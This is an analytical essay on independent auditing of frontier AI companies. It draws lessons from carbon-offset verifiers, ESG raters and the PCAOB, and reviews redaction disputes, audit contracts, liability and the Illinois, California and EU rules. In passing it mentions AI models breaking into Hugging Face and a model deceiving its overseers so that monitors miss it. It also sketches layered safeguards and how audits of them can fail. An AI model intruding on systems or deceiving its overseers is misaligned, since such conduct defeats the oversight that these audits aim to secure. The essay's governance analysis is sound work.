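Few people would object to a company removing instructions for a weapon or details of a security flaw, but it is much harder to decide what to do when the confidential information is also the main evidence. In its November assessment, METR tried to find out how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The details that would help the public judge the danger could also help a rival catch up, which might add to the danger.

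METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions. It could also disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers lose little by taking an auditor's word for clear evidence, but they would want to know how other experts interpret ambiguous evidence, and redaction prevents those experts from seeing it.

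A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on commercial grounds but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that an argument against publishing the report does not justify refusing to share it confidentially, and asked for a private copy by 11 December.

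Byrne's distinction is a good one. A second auditor, bound by the same confidentiality rules as the first, could read everything and report whether it agrees. A parliamentary committee may not be the ideal reader, since few of its members could judge the technical evidence and each extra copy makes a leak more likely. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving full reports to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarise it.

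METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report is a precedent for checking a company's redactions. METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts and commented on what Anthropic had removed. It also covered the redactions in its review of the report on Opus 4.6 and sabotage.

One gap in that check is that a company can leave evidence out of its report altogether, leaving nothing to redact. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) records that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions that the company had asked METR to comment on, but that it relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out.

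The other gap appears when the auditor writes the report and the company redacts it, as happened in November. The auditor can then disclose that it disagrees, but it can't restore the text. The contract could let an independent person with the necessary clearance settle such disputes within a fixed time. If Edwards is right that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one", that person should not come from the AI industry.

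### What the report should contain and when it should expire

Desai warns that customers may mistake a favourable but narrow report for a broader endorsement. An auditor might spend two weeks testing a chatbot's safeguards and never look at how the company uses the model internally. Most readers will miss this exclusion if it appears only in an appendix, so the report should state it beside the main conclusion.

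The report should also state how confident the auditor is in each finding. METR found that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" seen between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. This wording is useful because it specifies the kind of task and the period of comparison, and separates the firmer finding from the more doubtful one. Readers should also be told when the audit team isn't unanimous. Brinsa adds that the first finding was the judgment of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment.

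Audit findings can also go out of date. METR's review of Anthropic's August report covered the models as of 15 July and came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing areas, such as governance, with extra reviews after a major release or incident and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

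The difficult part is deciding which changes should end a finding. If every small update did, no company would have a valid audit for long, but if only a new model did, a company could weaken a safeguard and keep its clean report. A partial solution is to repeat a short test after each update. Suppose a model refused 990 of 1,000 harmful requests during the audit. If it still refuses 99% of such requests on average, it has less than a 1% chance of refusing 980 or fewer in a repeat, so a result that low should suspend the finding until the auditor investigates. The auditor has to keep the requests secret and replace them periodically. The company should have to report changes within days if they affect findings that no quick test can check, such as who has the authority to stop a release.

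### Contract terms to insist on

- The auditor chooses which documents, logs and employees it examines, and the company answers requests by a fixed deadline.
- The auditor gets the exact model the company will release or use internally, with and without safeguards, and enough time and computing power to test it.
- The auditor can keep its test questions and working notes where the company can't read them.
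- The company may correct factual errors before publication, but it can't veto the report, delay it past an agreed date or change its conclusions.
- The contract lists the permitted reasons for redaction. The auditor may disclose how much the company removed, under which reason, and whether it affects the conclusions.
- Someone independent of both parties decides disputes over redactions, and at least one outside body can read the full report in confidence.
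- The company must report changes that could invalidate a finding. If it quotes the audit, it must include the exclusions and the expiry date.
- If the company ends the work early, the auditor may publish what it has found so far and list the requests that the company refused.

The company should publish these terms with the report, because outsiders can't tell whether a confidential contract contains a veto.

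### Signs that an audit was weaker than it looks

- The auditor "had access to" a great deal, but the report doesn't list what it read, whom it interviewed or what the company refused.

- There are no blacked-out passages, yet the argument rests on internal tests or surveys that the report only summarises.

- There is no statement about redactions at all. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* includes a short one: except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. An auditor who can't write that sentence should explain why.

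- A result falls just on the favourable side of a threshold. From figures in the private version of Anthropic's August report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a research speed-up of 1.97, as Brinsa relates. "About 2" would have told readers more than the public version's "not yet".

- The company publishes a quotation from the auditor but not the report.

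## Checking the auditors

A careful reader can spot some weak audits from the published report alone. The others are found only if someone with enough information looks for them, and little changes unless that person has some power over the auditor. Several bodies oversaw carbon verifiers and were supposed to have both the information and the power.

### Who supervised the carbon verifiers

Every verifier that works under Verra's rules needs accreditation from a member of the International Accreditation Forum, a worldwide association of bodies that check auditors and laboratories. Verra treats this as a guarantee of competence and impartiality. Verra's staff also review each audit before it issues credits. Verra says they frequently find problems and then refuse the credits, reduce their number or make the verifier deal with the issue. Since 2024 Verra has scored verifiers on accuracy, consistency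 and adherence to its standards, and those with poor scores must improve or risk suspension.

According to Ostfeld's *Offsetting Accountability* (2025), written for Transparency International U.S., Verra had never suspended a verifier before it acted against four over rice projects in China. Only small projects could use the method, so developers had split large operations into dozens of nearly identical projects, each just under the size limit. One consultancy had written many of the applications, which covered overlapping or neighbouring fields, and many won approval on the same day. A verifier who saw one project at a time could have missed the pattern, but Verra received all 37 and was much better placed to notice it.

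The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, founded in 2021, assesses registries and their methods, and credits issued under an approved method can carry its quality label. The council doesn't accredit or monitor verifiers, so a labelled credit still depends on a verifier whom the project developer chose and paid. When the council approved three forest methods in November 2024, two members of its expert panel resigned.

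Buyers can also consult private firms that rate individual credits. These firms have an interest in finding faults that a registry missed. Mongabay reported that one of them, Renoster, proposed paying verifiers a bonus for detecting excess credits. But credit raters seem to disagree with one another, as ESG raters do. A comparison of four of them, which the campaign group Carbon Market Watch commissioned in 2023, found that they could judge the same project quite differently.

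### Why a registry may not want to find errors

Verra charges a fee for every credit it issues. In 2023 these fees brought in $23 million, nearly 80% of its revenue. If stricter reviews had cut the number of credits by a tenth, Verra would have lost about $2.3 million, or 8% of its revenue. Verifiers also pay Verra registration fees, though these bring in much less.

Registries compete for projects too. Ostfeld cites a study of forest methods that found the same project could earn up to 14 times as many credits under one method as under another. A registry that tightens its methods may therefore lose projects to a more generous one. Project developers and buyers of credits also sit on Verra's board and advisory committees.

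Verra loses money when the verifiers it supervises become stricter, much as the verifiers do, though this doesn't prove that its staff approve credits they believe to be bad. An AI oversight body that depended on a fee for each completed audit or approved model would have the same conflict of interest.

Correcting an error late is also expensive for a registry and doesn't undo much. In September 2025, almost two years after South Pole had left the Kariba project, Verra announced it was cancelling the project's excess credits and seeking compensation for 15 million of them. Credits that companies had already used were left unchanged. In another case, more than 140 companies used credits from a Brazilian project while it was suspended by Verra, according to *Multinational Corporations Retired Offsets From Verra-Run Carbon Offsets Project In Brazil*, a campaign group's account in Scoop of a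 Wall Street Journal investigation. Anyone who sets up AI audits should decide beforehand what happens to a model already in use if its audit report is withdrawn.

### Outsiders found most of the large errors

| Problem | Who exposed it | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated forest baselines | Academic researchers | Satellite images of similar forests without projects |
| Kariba | Journalists | Forest loss far below the forecast |
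| Over-credited cookstoves | Academic researchers | Project figures that clashed with published research |
| Villagers not consulted about a Cambodian forest project | Human Rights Watch | Dates in the project's first audit report |
| Rewritten ESG ratings | Academic researchers | Two copies of the same data, downloaded two years apart |

The oddest of these cases is the South Cardamom project in Cambodia, which was required to get local people's consent before it began. According to its 2018 audit report, activities started in January 2015, but the first documented consultation was in August 2017, 31 months later. Verra still took no corrective action until Human Rights Watch shared its preliminary findings in May 2023. One of the verifiers told Human Rights Watch that the timing had been outside the scope of its work.

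The list makes outsiders look somewhat better than they are, because an error that Verra's staff corrected before issuing any credits would never have become a scandal. But a verifier and the registry had already approved every carbon project on the list.

Outsiders could do this because they had evidence to compare the claims with. Satellites can photograph a forest without the project developer's permission, registries publish many project documents, and people who live near a project can talk to reporters. But no major registry discloses all of its project documents, and analysts often can't reproduce a credit calculation from what is public. Much of the material is in PDFs with no common format, so comparing hundreds of projects is slow.

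MSCI and Sustainalytics removed their public databases of ESG scores in 2025, according to the ERM Sustainability Institute's *Rate the Raters 2025* (2025).

AI audits give outsiders far less to work with. Researchers can test a public model, but they have nothing like satellite images to show them what a company does with an unreleased one. If a company retires a model, outsiders can no longer repeat the tests. AI companies should therefore have to keep every audited version, and auditors should publish their findings in a common format. People with inside access will still have to do much of the checking.

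### The C-Quest Capital case

Public data wouldn't have been enough to prove the fraud that American prosecutors allege at C-Quest Capital, a developer of cookstove projects. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges In Multi-Year Fraud Scheme* (2024) that surveys in Malawi and Zambia in August 2021 showed about half the emission cuts the company had expected. Ken Newcombe, the company's founder and chief executive, allegedly called this "a disaster for us". After some emails about what to do, he and two colleagues allegedly agreed to change the results and had someone outside the company fill in survey forms to match.

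They also allegedly interfered with the samples used to estimate how many stoves were working. If a stove in the sample was broken or missing, employees allegedly repaired or rebuilt it and then reported it as operational. In a project with 10,000 stoves, of which 6,000 work, a fair sample of 100 would find about 60 working. If employees fix the other 40 first, all 100 are counted as working, and the project gets credit for about 4,000 stoves that don't work. An unannounced visit to stoves picked by the verifier would help, but a larger sample would help only if it included too many broken or missing stoves for employees to fix.

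Newcombe sat on Verra's board from 2007 to 2023, and C-Quest was central to developing the method it used. The verifiers Carbon Check (India) and Earthood had each approved C-Quest projects. Prosecutors haven't accused either verifier of a crime, and Ostfeld found no public action by Verra against them.

It isn't entirely clear who uncovered the affair. Prosecutors declined to charge the company because it had reported the misconduct before they knew of it, cooperated and agreed to cancel credits. Channel 4 News (2024), a British broadcaster, says the charges followed its investigation. Verra then cancelled five million C-Quest credits, as Keating reported in *Verra cancels five million 'overissued' cookstove credits listed by C-Quest Capital*.

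The former chief operating officer, Jason Steele, pleaded guilty and is cooperating with prosecutors. Newcombe denies wrongdoing and blames a plot by an investor to seize the company (Carbon Pulse, *Former CQC boss Newcombe denies wrongdoing allegations*, 2024). The other defendant, Tridip Goswami, was the company's head of carbon accounting. A judge postponed the trial in December 2024 because Newcombe was having cancer treatment (Carbon Pulse, *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial*, 2024), and C-Quest filed for liquidation in February 2025 (Archer, *Carbon Project Investor C-Quest Hits Ch. 7*, 2025). The Climate Litigation Database's entry on *United States v. Newcombe* shows no verdict, but it also omits the postponement, so it may be incomplete.

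### What regulators require of ESG raters

Governments have started to supervise ESG raters directly. The EU's Regulation 2024/3005, which applies from 2 July 2026, requires raters that operate in the EU to get authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority or to qualify through one of the routes for foreign firms. They must publish their methods and data sources, and manage and disclose conflicts of interest. A rater can't sell consulting, audits or credit ratings from the same legal entity, but it can run some other businesses there if it keeps their staff and decisions separate from its ratings work.

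Separate companies may not be enough. Vigeo Eiris was a separate company when Moody's bought a majority of it, and its ratings of Moody's clients still rose. A regulator would have to check who sets the analysts' budgets and bonuses as well as which company employs them.

Britain is moving more slowly. Raters will need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority from June 2028. The rules the regulator proposed in December 2025 cover similar topics, including governance, transparency, conflicts of interest and complaints.

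Neither regime prescribes what raters measure or how they score it, and the EU regulation forbids authorities to interfere with the content of ratings. If a government set the scores, it would be giving its own opinion of companies, and investors would lose whatever they gain from having several opinions. These laws should reduce hidden conflicts of interest and make disagreements easier to understand, but raters will still disagree.

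It is too early to measure the effect of the European rules. ERM received 386 full or partial responses to a survey of sustainability staff at companies, and found that their trust in raters' accuracy had risen from 2.86 out of 5 in 2023 to 3.12 in 2025. ERM thinks greater transparency may have helped. But these companies receive the ratings, so they may also trust a rater more because it now rates them higher. Japan's financial regulator reported better transparency after introducing a voluntary code.

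Regulation went less well in India, where S&P Global, Sustainalytics and LSEG (which now owns Refinitiv) withdrew their services after the regulator introduced requirements that some raters found cumbersome. ERM also notes that compliance costs fall hardest on small raters and may push them to merge. Because there are so few AI auditors, a rule that drove out three of them could do more damage than it prevented.

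### The American board that inspects financial auditors

People who propose supervision for AI auditors usually start from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 after Enron's collapse. It sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its standards and budget. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so an audit firm can't cut the board's income by complaining.

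The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors select audits and read the auditor's working papers. They found at least one serious deficiency in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and about 39% in 2024. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so these figures don't represent audits in general. A deficiency means that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion, though the opinion may still have been correct. Even so, inspections carried out only after scandals would have found only a tiny share of these cases.

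The board's record also shows how such a body can fail. Between 2015 and 2017, PCAOB employees leaked lists of planned inspections to KPMG, which had hired some of their former colleagues. KPMG staff then rechecked the listed audits, much as C-Quest employees allegedly repaired the stoves in the sample. KPMG learned of the leak from someone inside the firm and reported it. In 2019, the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for using the leaked lists and for cheating on training exams.

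Some of what inspectors find also stays secret. If they criticise a firm's general quality controls and the firm fixes the problem within a year, the board doesn't publish the criticism. This encourages firms to fix problems, but clients can't tell which firms had them.

Politicians can also weaken the supervisor. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its duties to the SEC, but the final law left this out. That September, another American regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, withdrew its year-old guidance on trading contracts based on carbon credits, saying it offered "limited value" (Mintz, *CFTC Withdraws Guidance on Carbon Credits*, 2026).

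### What could be done for AI auditors

| Check | Who could run it | What it needs | How it could be captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight board | A nonprofit with legal powers | Secure income, inspectors, access to working papers | AI companies or auditors fill its seats; a government uses it to favour its own industry |
| Repeat tests | The board, or a second auditor it appoints | The same model version and the same access | The company learns what will be repeated; auditors go easy on each other |
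| Comparison with later incidents | An investigator separate from the board | Compulsory incident reports, and audit findings precise enough to be wrong | Companies decide what counts as an incident |
| Liability for negligent reports | Courts | A standard of care, and auditors with insurance | Contracts shift the cost back to the AI company |
| Whistleblower channel | A public body | Legal protection and money for rewards | The company's lawyers see the reports first |

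### An oversight board for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. It would set minimum standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and revoke accreditation or impose fines. A government would approve its standards. The nonprofit could pay enough to compete with AI companies for staff because it would be outside the civil service.

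Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, propose a board with a different emphasis. They argue that writing fixed standards does harm, because inconsistent standards multiply and soon go out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a more capable model, then began to accept images and later to produce them. A standard written for the original product would have missed most of the new risks. Like accounting standards bodies, their board would keep revising its guidance and answer auditors' questions as new cases came up. It would rely mainly on principles, with some minimum rules.

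The proposals are compatible, but I wouldn't be in a hurry to give both jobs to one body.

Verra both writes the methods and supervises the verifiers, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a bad credit, as the dispute over the 95 overstated projects showed. A board that had written a poor test would have a reason to blame the auditor who used it. If one body must do both jobs, someone else should investigate serious failures.

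To protect the board from capture, Brundage and colleagues recommend several sources of funding, substantial representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and letting several governments appoint and remove members. Sharing that power would make it harder for one government to control the board, but governments that disagree could leave seats empty. That risk would be smaller if members served fixed, staggered terms and the remaining members filled any seat still vacant after a deadline.

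The board also needs penalties short of a ban, because losing even one auditor would hurt the field. It could publish the deficiencies it finds, require a second reviewer on the auditor's next few reports, or bar the auditor from one subject. Verra's suspensions, for example, covered only farming and forestry projects.

### Repeating part of an audit

Brundage and colleagues suggest an AI version of Gujarat's back-checks, in which a second auditor with equivalent access repeats an audit.

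Repeating a random fifth of the findings may be enough to make leniency unprofitable. In the earlier invented example, leniency was profitable until the chance of exposure reached 9%. If the board repeats 20% of findings, and repeating a false finding exposes it half the time, the chance of exposure is 10%, just above that threshold. If a round of audits at six companies takes roughly 60 person-years, repeating a fifth of the work would take about 12 person-years.

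Neither the company nor the first auditor should know beforehand which findings the board has picked. The board should employ at least some of the people who do the repeats, because a firm that expects a rival to review it next year has a reason to go easy on that rival. Before 2002, American accounting firms reviewed one another, and a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy, Arthur Andersen announced that it had passed a review by Deloitte.

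Repeating an audit can't settle a judgment such as "very low" risk. For such judgments, the board can check whether the first auditor considered the important evidence and explained its reasoning, but it shouldn't punish the auditor just because the board would have reached a different conclusion.

### Comparing audits with what happened later

The most natural test of an auditor is whether later evidence supports its clean reports. This works for common failures. If an auditor reports that a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful requests and the company's logs later show 90%, the auditor should explain the difference, although attackers may have improved since the audit.

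Checking auditors' ratings against outcomes works badly for disasters. Suppose auditors rate the risk of catastrophe at each of six companies as below 0.1% a year, and five years pass without one. Even if the true risk were 9.5% a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no catastrophe in those 30 company-years (0.905³⁰), so the record can't rule out a risk almost a hundred times higher than the auditors stated. Confirming 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 company-years without a catastrophe, or 500 years with six companies. A single catastrophe wouldn't prove the auditors wrong either, since unlikely events sometimes happen.

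Near-misses give an investigator more evidence. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past the model's training, then a filter, and then a monitor that watches accounts, and each stops 90% of the attempts that reach it. Of 10,000 attempts, about 1,000 get past the training, 100 of those get past the filter, and 10 of those get past the monitor. If an auditor had reported that the filter stops 99%, the investigator would expect about 10 requests to reach the monitor but would find about 100. The investigator could detect the auditor's error even if the monitor had stopped all 100.

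Multiplying the layers' failure rates to estimate the chance of a disaster is riskier, because the layers may fail together. Someone who can get past the training may well get past the filter too. Near-misses also include only the failures that somebody noticed, so a model that successfully deceived its overseers would not appear among them.

It is also difficult to get companies to report near-misses. A company that looks hard for them will find more than a careless one, so a simple count would make it look worse. Manheim and colleagues say auditors should treat it as a warning sign if a company's own staff have flagged no safety failures before the audit. They also want auditors to report the failures they find, even if the company fixes them before release. Otherwise, the audit only helps that company debug its own system, and other companies learn nothing from the failure.

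Since 1976, pilots and others in American aviation have been able to report unsafe events confidentially to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. A reporting system for AI could likewise separate the people who collect reports from those who impose fines. It shouldn't protect a company from investigation after serious harm, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, and it would need a definition of a near-miss that companies can't narrow.

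### Making auditors liable

Liability for negligent reports would give auditors a financial reason to be careful even when no inspector was looking. But the people most likely to suffer from an unsafe model have no contract with the auditor. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for ordinary negligence to a lender that had relied on their audit but was not their client. Some American states have since extended this liability to more third parties, but a stranger harmed by an AI model would be much further removed from the auditor than that lender was.

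An AI company knows who its auditor is and has plenty of lawyers. Brundage and colleagues point out that it could sue the auditor over a good-faith report that hurt its sales or share price. If companies can sue over harsh reports but victims can't sue over lenient ones, liability will make auditors more lenient.

Very large liabilities also cause problems. Once a claim exceeds everything the auditor owns, increasing it adds no deterrent, and the auditor may refuse to audit the riskiest companies, where an audit would be most useful. Brundage and colleagues therefore favour a "safe harbor", a legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, provided that it doesn't leave both the auditor and the AI company free of responsibility for the same harm.

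A workable rule might shield auditors from all liability for honest adverse findings, cap damages for negligence at some multiple of the fee, and lift the cap for an auditor who knowingly signs a false report. The law should also bar the AI company from agreeing to pay the auditor's damages, because such an agreement would remove the deterrent and give the auditor another reason to favor the company. Defining negligence would be the hardest part while auditing standards are still so undeveloped. If following a checklist is enough to escape liability, auditors will do only what the checklist requires, as many carbon-offset verifiers did.

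### Giving insiders someone to tell

Insiders were important at both C-Quest and KPMG, where the evidence was in emails and leaked lists that no outsider would have seen. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to people who reveal that a company has deceived its auditor or left out something important. The bounties should be open to the auditor's staff as well, since they may be the only people who know that a partner softened a finding.

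The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. A voluntary AI scheme would have no fines to share, so rewards would have to come from the common pool that pays for audits. They would also have to be large, because an employee with $5 million of shares in an AI company could lose $2.5 million by reporting a scandal that halved the share price.

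Money will attract some false or trivial reports, and an employee with a grudge could use the channel to hold up a release. The body that receives reports therefore needs technical staff who can check them quickly, and the authority to ask the auditor to look at particular logs without revealing who made the report. Employees' confidentiality agreements should state plainly that they don't apply to such reports. Manheim and colleagues call for auditors' own confidentiality agreements with AI companies to be public, so that readers know what an auditor may be unable to tell them.

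## How the current AI audit rules measure up

None of the rules that AI companies face in December 2026 gives anyone the job of inspecting their auditors' work, and only one of them, in Illinois, makes audits compulsory. These are the main ones:

- The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary two-page agreement that President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.)
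- SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires a yearly independent audit from 2028.
- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make AI companies publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
- The safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and it calls for outside evaluations of the most capable models.

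| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Law | Law | Voluntary, but backed by a law |
| What outsiders check | Whether the company's safety controls work | Whether the company complied with the law and its own framework | Nothing compulsory | How dangerous a model is |
| Against which standard | Minimum standards that each company should have by 31 January 2027 | The law, and the framework the company wrote | The company's own framework | The company's own risk limits, and the code's rules on testing |
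| Who chooses and pays | The company | The company, but the fee can't depend on the result | The company, if it uses anyone | The company |
| How independent the outsider must be | "Independent", undefined | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No rule | Independent of the company and qualified for the risk in question |
| Guaranteed access | None | All materials "reasonably necessary" | None | Adequate access, information and time |
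| Who sees the result | A committee of the company's board | The public and the state, after the company's redactions | The public gets a summary of any outside involvement | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Who oversees the outsider | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody, though California is setting up a register | Nobody directly |
| What follows a bad finding | The board committee should make sure the company fixes it | A fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million, if the company broke the law | A fine, if the company broke the law | The company must reconsider the risk; the European Commission can fine it under the AI Act |

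### Hiring an auditor before there is a standard

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external "auditor or evaluator" also assesses the controls. An independent board committee hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

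The board committee is the best part of the accord. Managers can easily bury a report that only they receive, and at the factories in Gujarat, honest reports changed little unless somebody acted on them.

According to Stan, the companies should hire an auditor by 31 December, a month before their minimum standards for technical controls are due on 31 January. A company may be tempted to ask its new auditor what those standards should contain, and the auditor would then be checking its own advice. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, so they will write the standards they are audited against.

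A company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract, whether for a few days of tests or for a year's work with full access.

Desai makes the same objection, pointing out that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain if AI companies had to use accredited assessors. The criticism is sound, but accreditation as a remedy deserves more suspicion, because a badly designed scheme could favour large assurance firms over nonprofits that know the models better.

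The accord sets no legal penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies still have some reason to comply because they need the government's goodwill. A company that falsely told customers it had been audited might also break ordinary consumer-protection law.

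### What an Illinois auditor will certify

The Illinois law applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and have an auditor check each year whether they complied.

Much of the audit will therefore test whether a company kept rules it wrote for itself. Suppose company A promises not to release a model until outside specialists have spent four weeks trying to bypass its safeguards, then gives them only three weeks. Company B promises to "consider external testing where appropriate" and does none. The auditor would have to report a deviation at company A but might find nothing wrong at company B.

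The fines reward vague promises for the same reason. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. OpenAI takes in that much every ten and a half minutes at its current revenue, so the money hardly matters. But its lawyers would still rather not have a public violation on record, and the easiest way to avoid one is to promise less. The law lets companies weaken a framework at any time if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

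The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could make the audit much more useful. It is in the section on frameworks, and the auditor has to check compliance with that whole section. An auditor could reasonably conclude that it has to examine whether a claim of "very low" risk is misleading, much as METR did with Anthropic's. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a mistaken claim isn't necessarily a violation, but judging whether it was reasonable requires looking at the evidence for it. The auditor's contract should state that the audit includes examining such claims, because a company could otherwise insist on the narrower reading.

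The law also partly settles which baseline to use. It excludes the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form outside an AI model. A company therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by showing that a competitor's model gives them too. An auditor should compare a new model with the internet alone, not with last year's best model.

The first public reports may be slow to appear. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor both start on 1 January 2028, so an audit that month would have almost no record to examine. The law also sets no deadline for finishing the audit. If it allows a company to hire its first auditor in December 2028, and the work takes six months, the company could publish the report in July 2029, three years after the governor signed the law. A company that never completed an audit could be fined.

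### How the Illinois law defines a qualified, independent auditor

In committee, the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, objected that nothing in the bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Senators then amended the bill. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

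The final text requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. That should exclude most unqualified people. But the company decides whether its auditor is competent, and it doesn't need Illinois to approve its choice. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not yet for AI safety.

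TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, complained that the law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations". This fairly describes some judgments about catastrophic risk, though TechNet has an interest in saying so because it represents companies that might be audited. Many of the questions auditors would answer are factual, such as whether the company published a required report or who had the authority to stop a release.

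The independence rule is stronger than the accord's, but it bars a company from hiring an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, without defining that term. The term presumably covers shares, and may or may not cover a consulting contract or free use of a company's models. The rule doesn't seem to cover cases where a fund owns part of both businesses, since that doesn't give either one an interest in the other. A shared owner appears to have influenced ratings at KLD.

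The ban on fees that depend on the result is sensible, but auditors will still be under pressure to be lenient, mainly because they fear losing the client. Illinois already requires AI companies to share the cost of administering the law, so it could later collect audit fees the same way and let someone other than the company choose the auditor.

### What the Illinois auditor and the public may see

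The law guarantees the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full text of anything the company has published with redactions. It doesn't mention interviews with staff or tests of the model. An auditor could argue that it needs both, but should settle this before signing the contract.

The company may restrict note-taking and forbid the auditor to copy or keep materials. These restrictions make sense for instructions that could help someone build a weapon. But if a company applied them to everything, the auditor would leave with hardly any working papers, and nobody could properly check the audit afterwards.

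The best provisions concern the report. The lead auditor has to sign the results. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the method and the kind of information the auditors reviewed. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and its own summary. It must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy, but the law gives them no explicit right to anything more. An AI company could therefore call an embarrassing passage a trade secret and withhold it from the only officials who can act on it. Those officials might still obtain the full text in a lawsuit, because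 the company must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

### California has rules for auditors but no compulsory audits

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law follow the same basic template. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in California or New York law. Those two states require companies to describe how they use outside assessors and, when they release a model, to report how far the assessors were involved, so a company that used none can comply by saying so.

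This requirement is weak, but it has an advantage over a yearly audit because it applies to each new model. Before relying on a model, a reader can see whether anyone outside the company has tested it. An annual report could easily arrive after the company has replaced the model.

California has also started to regulate the auditors. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the state enacted two further measures in 2026. SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bans unregistered firms from offering AI audits. Virginia ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. (The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group that testified on the California bills and advised on the wording of the Illinois one.)

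Illinois will require audits but does not set qualifications for auditors, which California is developing without requiring audits. The two approaches would work better together. For instance, Illinois could accept only auditors registered in California, once registration there requires auditors to meet substantive standards and does not just list their names.

The kind of licence Virginia is studying could keep out more incompetent auditors than a register does. But a small nonprofit might wait months for a licence, and an unfriendly official could refuse to give one to a critic.

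### How a shortage can excuse an evaluation in Europe

The EU code focuses more on how dangerous a company's model is than on whether the company followed its procedures. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model for each serious risk, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators must know the subject, have experience testing models and keep information secure. Signatories also agree to give some independent researchers free access to released models, so that not all evaluation depends on contracts.

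A company doesn't need an outside evaluation if it can show that the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It is also excused if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, but couldn't appoint one. In that case, it has to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

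The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators there are. But a company that rarely gives outsiders access to its models helps keep evaluators scarce, and could then benefit from the shortage. A regulator should ask the company who applied and why it turned them down.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar weakness in a proposal for compulsory tests by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. A company could release its model if CAISI missed a deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to meet its deadlines.

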